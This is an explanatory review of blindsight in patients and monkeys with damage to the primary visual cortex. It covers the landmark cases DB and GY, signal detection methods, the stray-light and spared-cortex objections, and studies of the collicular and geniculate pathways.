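# Blindsight and relative blindsight: when perception and awareness come apart

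## What is blindsight, and how was it discovered?

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex to respond correctly to things they say they do not see. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signal from the eyes, and destroying part of it blinds the matching part of the visual field. When a light flashes in this blind field, the patient will usually report seeing nothing. If an experimenter insists on a guess about where the light was, the patient may be right far more often than chance would predict.

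Psychologists first described blindsight in the early 1970s. Theorists of consciousness have argued over it ever since because it seems to separate taking in visual information from the experience of seeing, which ordinarily occur together. People with undamaged brains can show a laboratory counterpart, relative blindsight, in which they judge a stimulus equally well under two conditions but report seeing more of it in one.

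### How damage to V1 blinds

Most nerve fibres from the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, run through the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. Cells there pass the signal on to V1 (called "striate cortex" in older papers). Each side of the brain has its own V1, which receives signals from both eyes about the opposite half of the visual field. Light from the right of the point a person is looking at falls on the left half of both retinas, and both left halves send their signals to the left V1. Someone who loses the left V1 therefore goes blind to everything to the right of that point, whichever eye is open. Neurologists call this homonymous hemianopia.

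Neighbouring patches of V1 also serve neighbouring patches of the visual field, so a small injury leaves a small blind area in the corresponding place. *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* credits this point to work by Holmes in 1945. The rearmost tip of the cortex, the occipital pole, serves the centre of gaze. Patients whose injury spares it keep a little normal sight in the middle of an otherwise blind half of the visual field.

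V1 is the main destination of the optic nerve but not the only one. In *Blindsight revisited*, Weiskrantz (1996) counts ten brain targets that receive fibres from the retina, and notes that the routes bypassing V1 together contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. So a brain without V1 still receives a good deal of information from the eyes.

Clinicians map the loss by perimetry. The patient stares at a fixed mark while a machine flashes spots of light one at a time around the visual field. The patient presses a button on seeing a spot, and places where even the brightest spot gets no response count as blind. The map shows where the patient was willing to report seeing a spot, which is close to, but not necessarily the same as, where the patient can see.

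### Monkeys that could see and patients who could not

By the late nineteenth century, it seemed settled that humans could not see without V1. Foley and Kentridge, in *Type-2 Blindsight*, quote William James, who wrote in 1890 that losing V1 on one side takes half of vision and losing it on both sides takes all of it. But in 1917 George Riddoch found that some soldiers with bullet wounds to the visual cortex were conscious of moving things, though not of still ones, in fields that tested as blind. This remaining vision was conscious, and nobody yet suspected that people could have vision without awareness.

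Monkeys, by contrast, could still detect visual stimuli and tell them apart after surgeons had removed V1 on both sides, as Heinrich Klüver showed in 1942. In the 1960s, Alan Cowey mapped monkeys' damaged visual fields for his doctoral work. According to *Roots of blindsight*, a history of this research, he found that the blindness was not absolute, that sensitivity kept improving over months of testing, and that the defective region gradually shrank.

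The most famous of these animals was Helen, a rhesus monkey whose V1 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz had removed almost entirely. A year after the operation she seemed completely blind. This puzzled Nicholas Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's doctoral student at Cambridge, because frogs see without any visual cortex, using a midbrain structure that Helen still had. While Weiskrantz was away at a conference, Humphrey sat and played with her, offering a treat for any sign that she was using her eyes. Humphrey (2025) writes in *Phenomenal consciousness* that she was taking pieces of apple from his hand within hours and reaching for a small flashing light within a week. Seven years later she could run around a cluttered arena without hitting anything and pick peanuts off the floor.

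Helen had not regained her old sight. Humphrey (1974), in *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, concluded that she kept "ambient" vision, which guides an animal through space, but had permanently lost "focal" vision, which is used for inspecting things. According to the summary of her case in *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*, she could find her way about but could not recognise faces or food. Humphrey also had a hunch that Helen doubted she could see at all. When upset or frightened, she stumbled about as if in the dark. This is one observer's impression of one animal, so it is weak evidence, but human patients would soon express similar doubts about their own sight.

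Monkeys that lost V1 kept useful sight, while people who lost it appeared to have none. A difference between the species could explain this, but Weiskrantz and his colleagues noticed that the tests differed too. Experimenters cannot ask a monkey what it sees, so they gave it a choice and rewarded the right answer. Neurologists asked their human patients whether they saw anything, and believed them when they said no.

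### The studies of 1973 and 1974

Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost were among the first to try the animal approach on people. In 1973 they asked patients with wounds to the visual pathways to move their eyes towards lights that the patients said they could not see. The eye movements were loosely related to where the lights had been.

Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington, Michael Sanders and John Marshall went further the next year with a single patient, DB. He had an abnormal tangle of blood vessels at the back of the right side of his brain. In 1973 surgeons removed it along with about six centimetres of tissue, probably including most of V1 on that side. The operation relieved his symptoms but left him blind in the left half of his visual field. Weiskrantz's team asked him to look at, or point to, targets he said he could not see. They also made him guess whether a line was horizontal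 or vertical, and whether a figure was an X or an O. He protested, but did far better than chance. Scientific American reports that DB was astonished, since he had thought his guesses were random. The team named the ability blindsight and defined it as "visual capacity in a field defect in the absence of acknowledged awareness".

Early experiments of this sort used small bright lights, which can scatter inside the eye and reach healthy parts of the retina. More than thirty years later, Carey, Trevethan and colleagues (2012), in *Does delay impair localisation in blindsight?*, repeated the pointing and looking tasks with DB, using faint striped patches whose average brightness matched the screen. Each patch appeared for a tenth of a second at one of four places, 7° apart, far out in his blind field. (A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) DB's finger landed on average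 2.7° from the target, compared with 2.5° for five men of his age who could see the patches. His eye movements missed by 5.3° and theirs by 4.1°. When everyone had to wait four seconds before pointing, the errors changed little, averaging 2.83° for DB and 2.85° for the others. DB rated his awareness on every trial and never reported any. With only five men for comparison, the study could have missed a modest deficit in DB, but not a large one, and blind guessing would have produced much larger errors.

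Cowey and Petra Stoerig later returned to monkeys. They trained animals with V1 missing on one side to press one panel for "no light" and to respond differently to a light, which always appeared in the healthy half of the visual field. When they then showed lights in the affected half, the monkeys pressed "no light", even though they had already shown that they could locate lights there very well. Weiskrantz saw this as the research returning to where it began, since a monkey that can find a light but still reports that there is none behaves just as DB did.

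### GY, and what the data look like

Most of researchers' results come from one patient, GY. A road accident at the age of eight destroyed V1 on the left side of his brain, except for a small portion at the occipital pole. He is blind on the right side of his visual field, apart from about the central three degrees. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, quotes him recalling that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts". GY is valuable to researchers partly because he tolerates long, tiring testing sessions and partly because scans show the extent of his injury, whereas the metal clips left in DB's head rule out magnetic resonance imaging. GY is unusual, however, because his brain had decades to reorganise itself after a childhood injury, so what holds for him may not hold for someone who has a stroke at sixty.

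In 1997, Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz gave GY a detection test that is typical of the blindsight literature. Each trial had two intervals of 600 milliseconds. In one of them, a black disc 1° across flashed three times somewhere in his blind field. GY had to say which interval had held the disc, and whether he had been aware of anything. For each location, the experimenters counted his correct answers out of 100 and the trials on which he reported awareness. Guessing would give about 50 correct. When GY did not know where the disc would appear, he did better than chance at 8 of the 15 locations.

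Telling him the location in advance helped. At 9° and 12° out along the horizontal, he then answered correctly on 98 and 97 per cent of trials, but reported awareness on only 65 and 62 per cent. In every hundred trials at 9°, he reported no awareness on 35 and made two errors. Even if both errors fell among those 35, he was right on at least 33 of them, whereas guessing would give about 17 or 18.

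Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, showed DB a small striped patch so faint that he could not detect it in his healthy half-field. Six other people his age could not detect it either, but DB detected it easily in his blind field. He pressed one key to choose the interval in which the patch appeared and another to say whether he was aware, with instructions to press "unaware" only if he had no experience of any kind.

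| Patient and test | Correct | Trials with reported awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GY, blind field, 9° out, location known | 98% | 65% |
| GY, blind field, 12° out, location known | 97% | 62% |
| DB, blind field, tested on its own | 87% | 80% |
| DB, blind field, trials mixed with sighted-field trials | 84% | none |
| DB, sighted field, tested on its own | 50% | none |

The stimulus was the same in the third and fourth rows, and DB's accuracy was nearly the same, but he reported awareness on four in five trials in the third row and on none in the fourth. Researchers call success with no reported awareness type 1 blindsight, and success with a feeling that something happened, but no normal seeing, type 2. DB's case shows that one patient can have both.

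### What patients can do, and how well

Location and simple detection are the best-documented abilities, but patients have shown others. GY can judge which way a spot is moving, with close to 100 per cent accuracy in some conditions, and can trace the path of a moving target with his hand, even when it curves. Weiskrantz reports that when experimenters made the moving spot fainter, GY's reports of awareness fell sharply but his accuracy stayed high. DB could distinguish between line orientations, and between X and O. GY has also scored above chance at distinguishing emotional expressions on faces, which is surprising because patients do not seem to perceive whole objects in the blind field.

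Weiskrantz thought the findings on wavelength were the most counter-intuitive. Stoerig and Cowey measured how sensitive three patients were to light of different colours in their blind fields. Their sensitivity curves had the normal peaks and troughs but were lower by a factor of up to ten. The patients could also tell even fairly close wavelengths apart by guessing, though they said they experienced nothing. GY could name the colours of stimuli without any experience of colour.

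Performance in blindsight depends heavily on the stimulus. GY was at chance in detecting a patch of light that faded in gently, under conditions that suit normal vision, but nearly perfect when it appeared and disappeared slightly more abruptly. Performance also depends on the patient. Weiskrantz judged in 1996 that only a minority of people with V1 damage show blindsight when tested, perhaps because most injuries spread into neighbouring visual areas. The striking scores come from a few people whom researchers have tested very intensively.

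### Measuring sight without taking the patient's word

In yes/no detection, the experimenter presents a stimulus on some trials and nothing on others, and the person says whether it was there. Perimetry is a test of this type. The problem is that the answer depends both on how strong the person's internal signal is and on how strong it has to be before the person is willing to say "yes". If two night watchmen hear equally well, but one raises the alarm at every creak and the other only when a window breaks, the second will seem from their logbooks to have worse hearing.

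Two-interval forced choice, the method used in the 1997 test on GY, avoids this problem. The person knows that the stimulus appeared in one of two intervals and picks the one with the stronger signal, so a reluctance to say "yes" doesn't affect the result.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s and 1960s, puts numbers on the two things. It assumes that the internal signal varies randomly from moment to moment, and that a stimulus raises its average. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average with a stimulus and the average without one, in units of the noise (its standard deviation). The response criterion is the level the signal must reach before the person says "yes". Both come from the hit rate H, the share of stimuli that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F, the share of blanks that get one:

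d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations. A c of zero is neutral and a positive c is cautious, or conservative.

A person with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and a neutral criterion says "yes" to 77 of 100 stimuli and to 23 of 100 blanks. If the criterion (c) rises to 2 and sensitivity stays the same, the person says "yes" to only 11 of 100 stimuli and to almost no blanks, and would look very nearly blind in a clinic. The same person would still score about 86 per cent in two-interval forced choice. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), found that GY's criterion did differ significantly between the two kinds of test. Phillips gives the values as about 2 for yes/no detection and about zero for forced choice. Critics have suggested since 1983 that blindsight is only weak conscious vision combined with this kind of caution,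 and the question is still in dispute.

Researchers can also test awareness by asking people how sure they are of each answer, or by having them bet on being right. Suppose two people each get 75 answers right out of 100. One is sure of 70 of the right answers and only 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The other is sure of 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, which is 60 per cent of each. They are equally accurate, but only the first can tell a good guess from a bad one, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Cowey had GY bet on his answers. He was right on 70 per cent of detection trials but placed the best available bet on only 48 per cent, which they took as a sign that he was not aware of what he knew. Phillips objects that timid betting may show only a dislike of losing. The best policy under the study's payoffs was also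 to bet high every time, which takes no insight into one's own answers.

### Experience and information

"Awareness" in these experiments covers two ideas that philosophers distinguish. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when seeing red. It is access conscious if the person can use the information in it to reason, report and control action. The philosopher Ned Block made the distinction standard in a 1995 paper that used blindsight as a central example. In ordinary sight the two kinds of consciousness occur together. A driver who sees a red light experiences red and can also say that the light is red and brake.

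Blindsight appears to remove the experience of seeing. Humphrey describes it as perception without sensation, in which the patient picks up facts about the world but has no feeling of light arriving at the eye. He adds that DB did not feel the guesses to be his own. Patients also lose some access to the information. DB can use information from the blind field to point, and GY can use it to choose an interval, and these are voluntary acts, but patients seldom use it unless someone asks. The psychologist Anthony Marcel said in 1986 that a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Phillips calls the example fanciful because patients cannot make out a glass there, though he accepts that unprompted responses are rare. So blindsight is not a clean case of full access without experience.

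Weiskrantz concluded in 1998 that one cannot tell whether a person is conscious of something "simply by studying how good his performance is". Before blindsight was discovered, most researchers would have taken a long run of correct, deliberate answers about a stimulus as proof that the person had seen it. GY gives such answers about discs he says he was not aware of. If he is right about that, correct answers alone cannot prove awareness in anyone. This argument depends on treating a patient's denial as evidence that there was no experience. The 1974 definition was more careful, referring only to awareness that the patient did not acknowledge.

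## Could stray light or surviving visual cortex explain the results?

The results from DB and GY are evidence of blindsight only if the light they responded to fell on the blind field alone and the part of V1 serving that field was gone. In *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?*, Campion, Latto and Smith (1983) reviewed the literature and concluded that stray light or surviving V1 could account for every blindsight result published until then. They also raised the possibility that patients see weakly and hesitate to say so, which controls for light or anatomy cannot rule out.

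### Light that strays into the sighted field

When a bright spot falls on one part of the retina, the cornea, the lens and the retina itself scatter some of its light over the rest. Light also reflects off the screen and the walls. A patient with one healthy half-field could see this faint glow with normal vision and use it to guess whether a spot was present. The glow would also help the patient locate the spot, because it gets stronger as the spot nears the sighted field, and judge its colour, because scattered red light is still red. It would be little use for telling an X from an O, unless one figure gave off more light than the other.

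Campion's team tested the stray-light explanation on people with hemianopia by varying how much direct and how much scattered light came from the target. They also showed targets to people with normal sight inside the natural blind spot, which has no light receptors. According to *Did you see it?*, the blind spot lies about 16° from the centre of gaze, towards the temple, and measures roughly 6° by 7°. Anyone who detects a small light inside it must be using light that has spread beyond it. People did well on blindsight-style tests when scattered light was their only cue. This shows that scatter can produce such results, but not that DB or GY relied on it. At the time, even Legg, who was sympathetic to the idea of vision without V1, accepted in *Is subcortical vision necessarily mediated by the superior colliculus?* that good evidence for it in people was missing, and blamed the small, brief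 flashes that experimenters liked to use.

The blind spot also provides a control. DB is blind on the left, so the blind spot of his left eye lies inside his blind field. If a patient is really using scattered light, he should detect a target on the blind spot as well as one elsewhere in the blind field, since light scatters from both places. Weiskrantz reports that patients could not detect the light at all on the blind spot, but reliably detected it in the blind field around it. *Illumination by short-wavelength light inside the blind spot decreases light detectability* cites recordings of weak retinal responses to light aimed at the blind spot, which suggest that a little of the light scatters beyond it. This makes the control stricter, because the patients failed even with some scattered light available. The control only covers targets that fit inside the blind spot and are no brighter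 than the ones in the test.

Brightening the background is another way to defeat scatter. A standard formula for glare, the Stiles–Holladay formula, gives a rough idea of the amounts:

L = 10 E / θ²

L is the brightness of the scattered glow in candelas per square metre, E is the light reaching the eye from the target in lux, and θ is the angle in degrees between the target and the place where the glow falls. Take a disc 1° across, placed 9° from the sighted field, with a brightness of 100 candelas per square metre, about that of a dim computer screen. It sends about 0.024 lux to the eye, which produces a glow of about 0.003 candelas per square metre at the edge of the sighted field. A person could easily see that in a dark room. On a background of 50 candelas per square metre, it adds only 0.006 per cent, and people need a change of about 1 per cent to notice a difference. Eyes scatter about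 twice as much light at seventy as in youth, but the glow would still be far too weak to see against that background.

Barbur, Ruddock and Waterfield (1980), in *Human visual responses in the absence of the geniculo-calcarine projection*, measured how bright a flash had to be for GY to detect it against different levels of background light. The brighter the background, the more light he needed, much as in normal vision. They concluded that scattered light could not explain their data, though some of the data would fit that explanation quite well. GY could not tell the size or shape of a target, as would be expected if he were relying on a diffuse glow. His judgement of speed was normal, which is harder to explain by scatter.

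Dark targets are a cleaner test of the stray-light explanation because they take light away instead of adding it. In the 1997 experiment, GY had to detect black discs. The disc at 9° was about 6° from his remaining central vision. By the same formula, it would have dimmed the screen there by less than 0.01 per cent, however bright the screen was. Yet he detected it almost every time once he knew where to expect it.

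For DB, the best evidence against stray light comes from a faint striped patch used by Trevethan and colleagues, which he detected only in his blind field. The patch had the same average brightness as the screen, so it added almost no light overall. If he had detected it through light leaking into his sighted field, he would have had to see a weak, blurred trace of the patch there, where he could not see the patch itself.

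Eye movements can also bring a target into the sighted field, either when a patient glances towards the blind side or when unsteady fixation shifts a target near the border. Experimenters guard against this by tracking the eyes. Weiskrantz did so while GY traced the paths of moving spots with his hand throughout the blind half-field, and found GY's fixation excellent. Gazzaniga, Fendrich and Wessinger (1994), in *Blindsight Reconsidered*, complain that many of the early studies of DB did not monitor or control his eye movements, so readers "must simply have faith" that the targets fell where they should have. In the 2012 pointing study, though, each patch lasted only a tenth of a second, and the eye usually needs about twice that long to start moving towards something new.

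### Islands of V1

The second explanation is that the injury left part of V1 working. Because V1 is a map of the visual field, a small surviving piece would preserve vision in one small patch of the field, which ordinary perimetry could easily miss.

Fendrich, Wessinger and Gazzaniga (1992) reported a patient who fitted this description in *Residual Vision in a Scotoma* (a scotoma is a blind area in the visual field). C.L.T., a man in his fifties, had suffered a stroke at the back of the right hemisphere. Perimetry showed that he was blind in the left half of his visual field, except for some sight near the centre in the lower quarter. MRI showed damage to the fold that holds most of V1, but some tissue there had survived.

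A tiny patch of surviving vision is hard to find because nobody can hold their eyes perfectly still. Small drifts and jerks carry a target on and off the patch, so the patient scores a little above chance over a wide area. Fendrich's team corrected for this with an eye tracker that measures reflections from inside the eye, linked to a device that moved the image along with the eye, so that the target stayed on the same bit of retina. At many positions, C.L.T. had to say which of two intervals had held a high-contrast target. He could do this in an isolated island about 1° wide in the upper left quarter of his visual field, where he reported no awareness of the target. The area around the island was completely blind. Stray light cannot explain that pattern, since a target just outside the island would scatter as much light as one inside it.

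The result fitted poorly with the usual account of blindsight, in which the signal travels from the retina to the midbrain and on to other visual areas. That route should leave weak vision over a broad region. A 1° island with no residual vision around it looks more like a surviving scrap of V1. Such scraps would also help explain why blindsight is rare. Gazzaniga and colleagues cite two group studies, of 20 and 25 patients, in which only about a fifth showed signs of it. *Islands of residual vision in hemianopic patients* (Wessinger, Fendrich and Gazzaniga, 1997) reported the same patchy pattern in further patients. In 1999 Wessinger and colleagues reported islands in four of seven patients mapped with stabilised images. Within their islands, these four could locate targets, detect motion and distinguish shapes and wavelengths, but they had low confidence in their answers.

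Weiskrantz doubted that the spared tissue had been matched to C.L.T.'s island of residual vision, since the same tissue might have served the sight C.L.T. had kept near the centre of his visual field. He also suggested that residual vision might be patchy because many of the retinal cells that normally feed V1 degenerate after it is lost, leaving the retina uneven. This is possible, but nobody had shown that it produces islands as small and sharp-edged as C.L.T.'s.

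If the island account is right, it changes our understanding of the anatomy of blindsight more than its bearing on consciousness. C.L.T. still answered correctly about targets he said he was not aware of. Gazzaniga and colleagues accept this, and see blindsight as one example among many of perception outside awareness. C.L.T. has blindsight under the 1974 definition, and surviving cortex rules it out only if blindsight is defined as vision without V1. The philosopher Adam Morton noted, in a commentary published alongside Legg's, that Campion's team understood it that way.

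### Does GY have islands?

The best evidence comes from GY, and both sides have cited it. Gazzaniga and colleagues point out that, contrary to earlier reports, some of his left V1 survives. But the surviving part is at the occipital pole and serves only a small area of central vision, and experimenters usually test him well outside that area. When moving targets appeared outside that area, positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow in the brain, showed no activity in V1, although other visual areas responded.

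Scans alone cannot rule out surviving visual cortex. At 10° from the centre of gaze, one degree of the visual field takes up only about 1.5 millimetres of human V1, and PET blurs activity over several millimetres. A piece of surviving cortex as small as the one suspected in C.L.T. could have gone undetected.

GY's behaviour is stronger evidence. To follow moving targets throughout his blind half-field with islands alone, he would need a great many, spread evenly across the region, which is hard to reconcile with scans that show the tissue gone. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz also tested him with an eye tracker and the same kind of target as Fendrich's team used, and found no isolated islands. Their 1997 map did have gaps where GY did no better than chance. But his accuracy improved when he knew where the disc would appear, so the gaps may reflect where he was attending as well as what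 his cortex could do.

Gazzaniga and colleagues also object that GY's brain may have rewired itself after his childhood injury, but rewiring would not restore the V1 he lost. They contrast him with a 34-year-old woman who had lost V1 to surgery but whose neighbouring areas and midbrain were intact. She could not locate targets in her blind field by moving her eyes to them. Her case shows that intact routes around V1 do not guarantee blindsight, but it does not rule out blindsight without V1, particularly as small changes to the target can make GY himself fail.

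DB is a much weaker case against islands. Phillips notes that nobody has carefully mapped DB's lesion, because of the metal clips in his head. DB's blind area has also shrunk from half of the visual field to part of the lower left quarter, with a patch of partly preserved vision about 10° wide inside it. Gazzaniga and colleagues infer that his surgeons removed less of V1 than everyone had thought. Islands could therefore still explain the famous results from DB, even where scattered light can't.

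The same group doubts the results from the three patients who could tell wavelengths apart. All three had incomplete blind areas, and the experimenters placed some targets close to intact vision without controlling eye movements. Large targets could also have covered an undetected island of intact vision. GY's ability to name colours is less open to this objection.

A general island account also predicts that patients with more V1 left have more residual vision, but Willis, Hameed and colleagues (2025) found no such relationship among 39 patients (*Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*). Some patients may still depend on surviving V1. A 2024 review, *The Role of Population Receptive Field Sizes in Higher-Order Visual Dysfunction*, notes that V1 still responds to visual stimuli in some people with blindsight, and treats the dispute as open.

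### People without a hemisphere and monkeys without V1

Surgeons sometimes remove one whole side of the cerebral cortex, usually to stop severe epilepsy. This leaves no V1 on that side, so surviving islands of it cannot explain any vision that remains in the opposite half of the visual field. In 1991 Alain Ptito and colleagues reported that such patients could detect targets and discriminate movement there. *Have I Been Touched?* (2024), a review of awareness in touch, uses these cases to rule out surviving cortex.

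These patients are poor evidence for this purpose. Gazzaniga and colleagues observe that when the patients do better than chance, they can generally say what they experienced, so they do not have blindsight. If the damage occurred before or soon after birth, the brain may also have reorganised. *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage* (Giaschi, Jan and colleagues, 2003) mentions another possibility, that the healthy hemisphere supports the remaining vision through its connections with the damaged side.

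Scattered light is a more serious problem. An Oxford team measured how bright a target had to be, in dim surroundings, for these patients without a hemisphere to detect it in the blind field. The team then blocked the blind field's direct view, so that only scattered light could reveal the target. The patients needed about the same brightness in both conditions. The team found no target that the patients could detect or discriminate without a usable amount of scattered light. A man who had lost V1 but kept the rest of the hemisphere did much better with a direct view of the target than with scattered light alone. This shows that the method could detect vision that did not depend on scatter, but it detected none in the patients without a hemisphere. Those patients had also lost all the visual areas around V1, so their failure does not show that V1 in particular is necessary.

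Experiments on monkeys can avoid both problems, because researchers have removed V1 completely in some animals and confirmed that none was left. Monkeys that have lost all of V1 on both sides have no islands and no sighted field for light to stray into, yet according to *Roots of blindsight* they keep some spatial and pattern vision. Experiments that leave part of V1 in place, including the one in Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, cannot test the island account.

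Gazzaniga and colleagues reply that monkeys keep far more vision than people after this kind of damage, so the two brains must differ. Weiskrantz answers that rhesus monkeys and people perform very similarly on tests of normal vision. That is a reason to expect similar wiring, but normal vision depends heavily on V1 in both species, so it may be weak evidence about the vision that remains without V1. Studying people who have lost V1 on both sides would be a better test. The neurologist Otmar Meienberg called for more work on such people in his reply to Campion's team. At the time, researchers had examined only a few, and the findings conflicted.

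| Finding | Could stray light explain it? | Could surviving V1 explain it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GY detects black discs 9° out | No, the change in light is far too small | Unlikely, given his scans and his tracking across the whole blind half-field |
| DB detects a patch in his blind field that he misses in his sighted field | No | Yes, since nobody has mapped his lesion |
| C.L.T. detects targets in a 1° island | No, neighbouring points would work too | Yes, this is the likeliest explanation |
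| Three patients distinguish wavelengths | Possibly, if targets strayed near sighted areas | Possibly |
| Patients without a hemisphere detect targets | Yes | No |
| Monkeys without any V1 find and discriminate targets | No | No |

GY is therefore the strongest human evidence that vision in the tested part of the field can survive without V1. The controls show that he gets information from his blind field, but not whether he also has some faint experience of what is there.

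## Which brain pathways carry the remaining vision?

Some signals from GY's eyes must reach the brain areas that guide his choices without going through the V1 he lost. Researchers have concentrated on two possible routes. In the collicular route, the retina signals to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes. The colliculus passes the signal to the pulvinar, a large cluster of cells in the thalamus, and the pulvinar passes it to visual areas of the cortex beyond V1. In the geniculate route, the signal goes from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), as in normal vision. But some LGN cells bypass V1 and connect directly to hMT+/V5, an area towards the side of the brain that responds strongly to movement. Researchers call the equivalent area in monkeys MT.

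Researchers first favoured the collicular route, partly because losing V1 badly damages the LGN. Most LGN cells send their fibres to V1, and they shrink or die when it is lost. But koniocellular cells, a type found mainly between the main layers of the LGN, survive in greater numbers, and anatomists have traced fibres from some of them directly to MT. The same layers also receive fibres from the superior colliculus, so a signal might travel from the retina to the colliculus, then to the LGN, and then to MT. Disabling the LGN would block this mixed route as well as the direct one.

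### How researchers test for blindsight in animals

The best evidence on these routes comes from monkeys, which cannot say whether they saw anything. Sepe and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to compare a monkey's responses to the same targets in two tasks. In the uncued task, a spot in the centre of the screen stays on and targets appear at unpredictable moments, as in perimetry. If the monkey keeps looking at the central spot, the experimenters count it as blind at the target's location. In the cued task, the central spot vanishes as the target appears, which cues the monkey to look somewhere. A monkey that looks at targets it ignored in the uncued task counts as having blindsight. Other teams use a yes/no test like Cowey and Stoerig's. Yoshida, Hafed and Isa (2017) point out in *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* that monkeys without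 V1 fail this test for targets they can locate when forced to choose.

These tests treat a failure to respond as equivalent to a patient's denial, but healthy animals can also fail to respond and still guess well. Osako, Sakurai and Hirokawa (2018), in *Subjective decision threshold for accurate visual detection performance in rats*, trained three rats to poke their noses into a port on the side where a light had flashed. If there had been no light, they earned water by staying at a central port. The rats missed about 20 per cent of the brightest lights and 80 per cent of the dimmest. On half the trials a shutter closed the central port after half a second, so a rat still waiting there had to pick a side. All three then chose the correct side more often than chance for the two brighter lights, and one did so even for the dimmest. The team attributed this to a cautious response criterion.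 An animal that guesses well without reporting a light may therefore only be reluctant to respond to a weak signal.

### Silencing the relays

To find out which route a monkey is using, researchers remove V1 on one side and wait for some vision to return. They then inject a drug that temporarily silences the cells in one relay. If the monkey stops responding to targets in the blind field, the relay was necessary for those responses.

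Schmid, Mrowka and colleagues tested the role of the LGN in *Blindsight depends on the lateral geniculate nucleus* (2010). Their two macaques were missing a patch of V1, which left a blind area between about 2° and 7° from the centre of gaze. A rotating checkerboard in that area still produced activity in MT and several other visual areas, at about 20 per cent of normal strength. The monkeys also looked at small, high-contrast spots there about half the time. When the team used a drug to silence the part of the LGN that serves the blind area, cortical activity fell to less than 5 per cent of normal and the monkeys no longer found the spots. They still found spots in the healthy half of the visual field, so the drug had not simply made them drowsy.

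Kinoshita, Kato and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight*, object that these small injuries left most of the LGN intact, unlike in patients such as GY. They removed nearly all of V1 on one side in two macaques and tested them 33 and 98 months later. By then only 34 and 18 per cent of the koniocellular cells on that side remained. Silencing the pulvinar made the monkeys slower and much less successful at looking at targets in the blind field.

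The pulvinar is close to the LGN, and the drug might have spread from one to the other. Kinoshita's team therefore used two viruses to block only the connection from the colliculus to the pulvinar. They injected the pulvinar with a virus that travels back along incoming nerve fibres and carries a gene for tetanus toxin, which stops nerve cells from passing on signals. They injected the colliculus with a virus carrying a switch that turns this gene on only in the presence of the antibiotic doxycycline. Only colliculus cells that connect to the pulvinar received both viruses, so the team could shut them down by giving the monkeys doxycycline. About ten days into the treatment, eye movements to some targets in the blind field became slower and less accurate. The effect was moderate and patchy, but a drug spreading between the pulvinar and the LGN cannot explain it.

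Takakuwa, Isa and colleagues (2021), in *Contribution of the Pulvinar and Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, then compared the two relays in the same animals on the same task. They silenced the pulvinar or the LGN, on either side of the brain, in two monkeys that had lost most of V1 on one side. The table gives the share of target positions, pooled across sessions, at which the monkey's typical eye movement missed with the relay silenced.

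| Relay silenced | Monkey O | Monkey T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulvinar, damaged side | 60% | 75% |
| LGN, damaged side | 34% | 77% |
| Pulvinar, healthy side | 2% | 3% |
| LGN, healthy side | 36% | 11% |

On the damaged side, the monkeys needed both the LGN and the pulvinar. On the healthy side, the pulvinar hardly mattered, so the monkeys seem to have come to depend on it only after losing V1. The healthy-side result is also evidence that the drug did not regularly spread from the pulvinar to the LGN, because that should have disrupted eye movements there too, at least in monkey O.

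### Evidence from patients

Brain imaging in patients mostly favours the geniculate route. Ajina and Bridge (2018), in *Blindsight relies on a functional connection*, scanned 14 people with V1 damage on one side while they viewed moving stimuli. In the patients with blindsight, but not in the others, hMT+/V5 responded to the movement and was sensitive to its speed. Activity in hMT+/V5 was linked to activity in the LGN, again only in the patients with blindsight, and the study found no such link with the pulvinar. An earlier study of white matter, which Willis and colleagues cite, found that the fibres between the LGN and hMT+/V5 were intact in patients with blindsight and damaged in those without. Unlike silencing a connection, imaging of this kind cannot prove that the connection is necessary.

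Some evidence from people also supports the collicular route. According to the review *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* (2017), blindsight can disappear when the stimuli are blue, and the colliculus receives very little information about that colour. Processing faces may depend on this route in particular. In *The Superior Colliculus and Amygdala Support Evaluation of Face Trait in Blindsight* (2020), the connection between the colliculus and the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions, was stronger in patients who showed blindsight for faces than in those who did not (0.44 against 0.20). Fearful faces in the blind field also lose their usual influence in patients with damage to the pulvinar, according to *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* (2018).

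These results conflict less than they seem to, since Ajina and Bridge used moving patterns, while the Japanese teams had monkeys look at small spots. Kinoshita's team suspects several routes survive and support different abilities. Age at injury may also matter, since the colliculus seems critical for motion blindsight after damage in early childhood, and the LGN after damage in adulthood.

Most blindsight studies test fewer than ten people. Willis and colleagues scanned the brains of 39 patients and tested them with two-interval forced choice. All 39 tried to detect drifting stripes, 24 moving dots, and 19 pictures of faces and places. The team classified 20 patients as having blindsight, but counted any above-chance score, whether or not the patient was aware of the stimulus. The amount of surviving V1 did not predict the scores on any test.

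Damage to hMT+/V5 did affect residual vision. None of the eight patients with some damage there showed any residual vision for moving dots or for faces and places. Only two did well with the drifting stripes, and they had lost just 2 and 20 per cent of the area. Damage to V4, an area involved in colour and shape, did not affect the detection of faces and places, although the team had expected it to.

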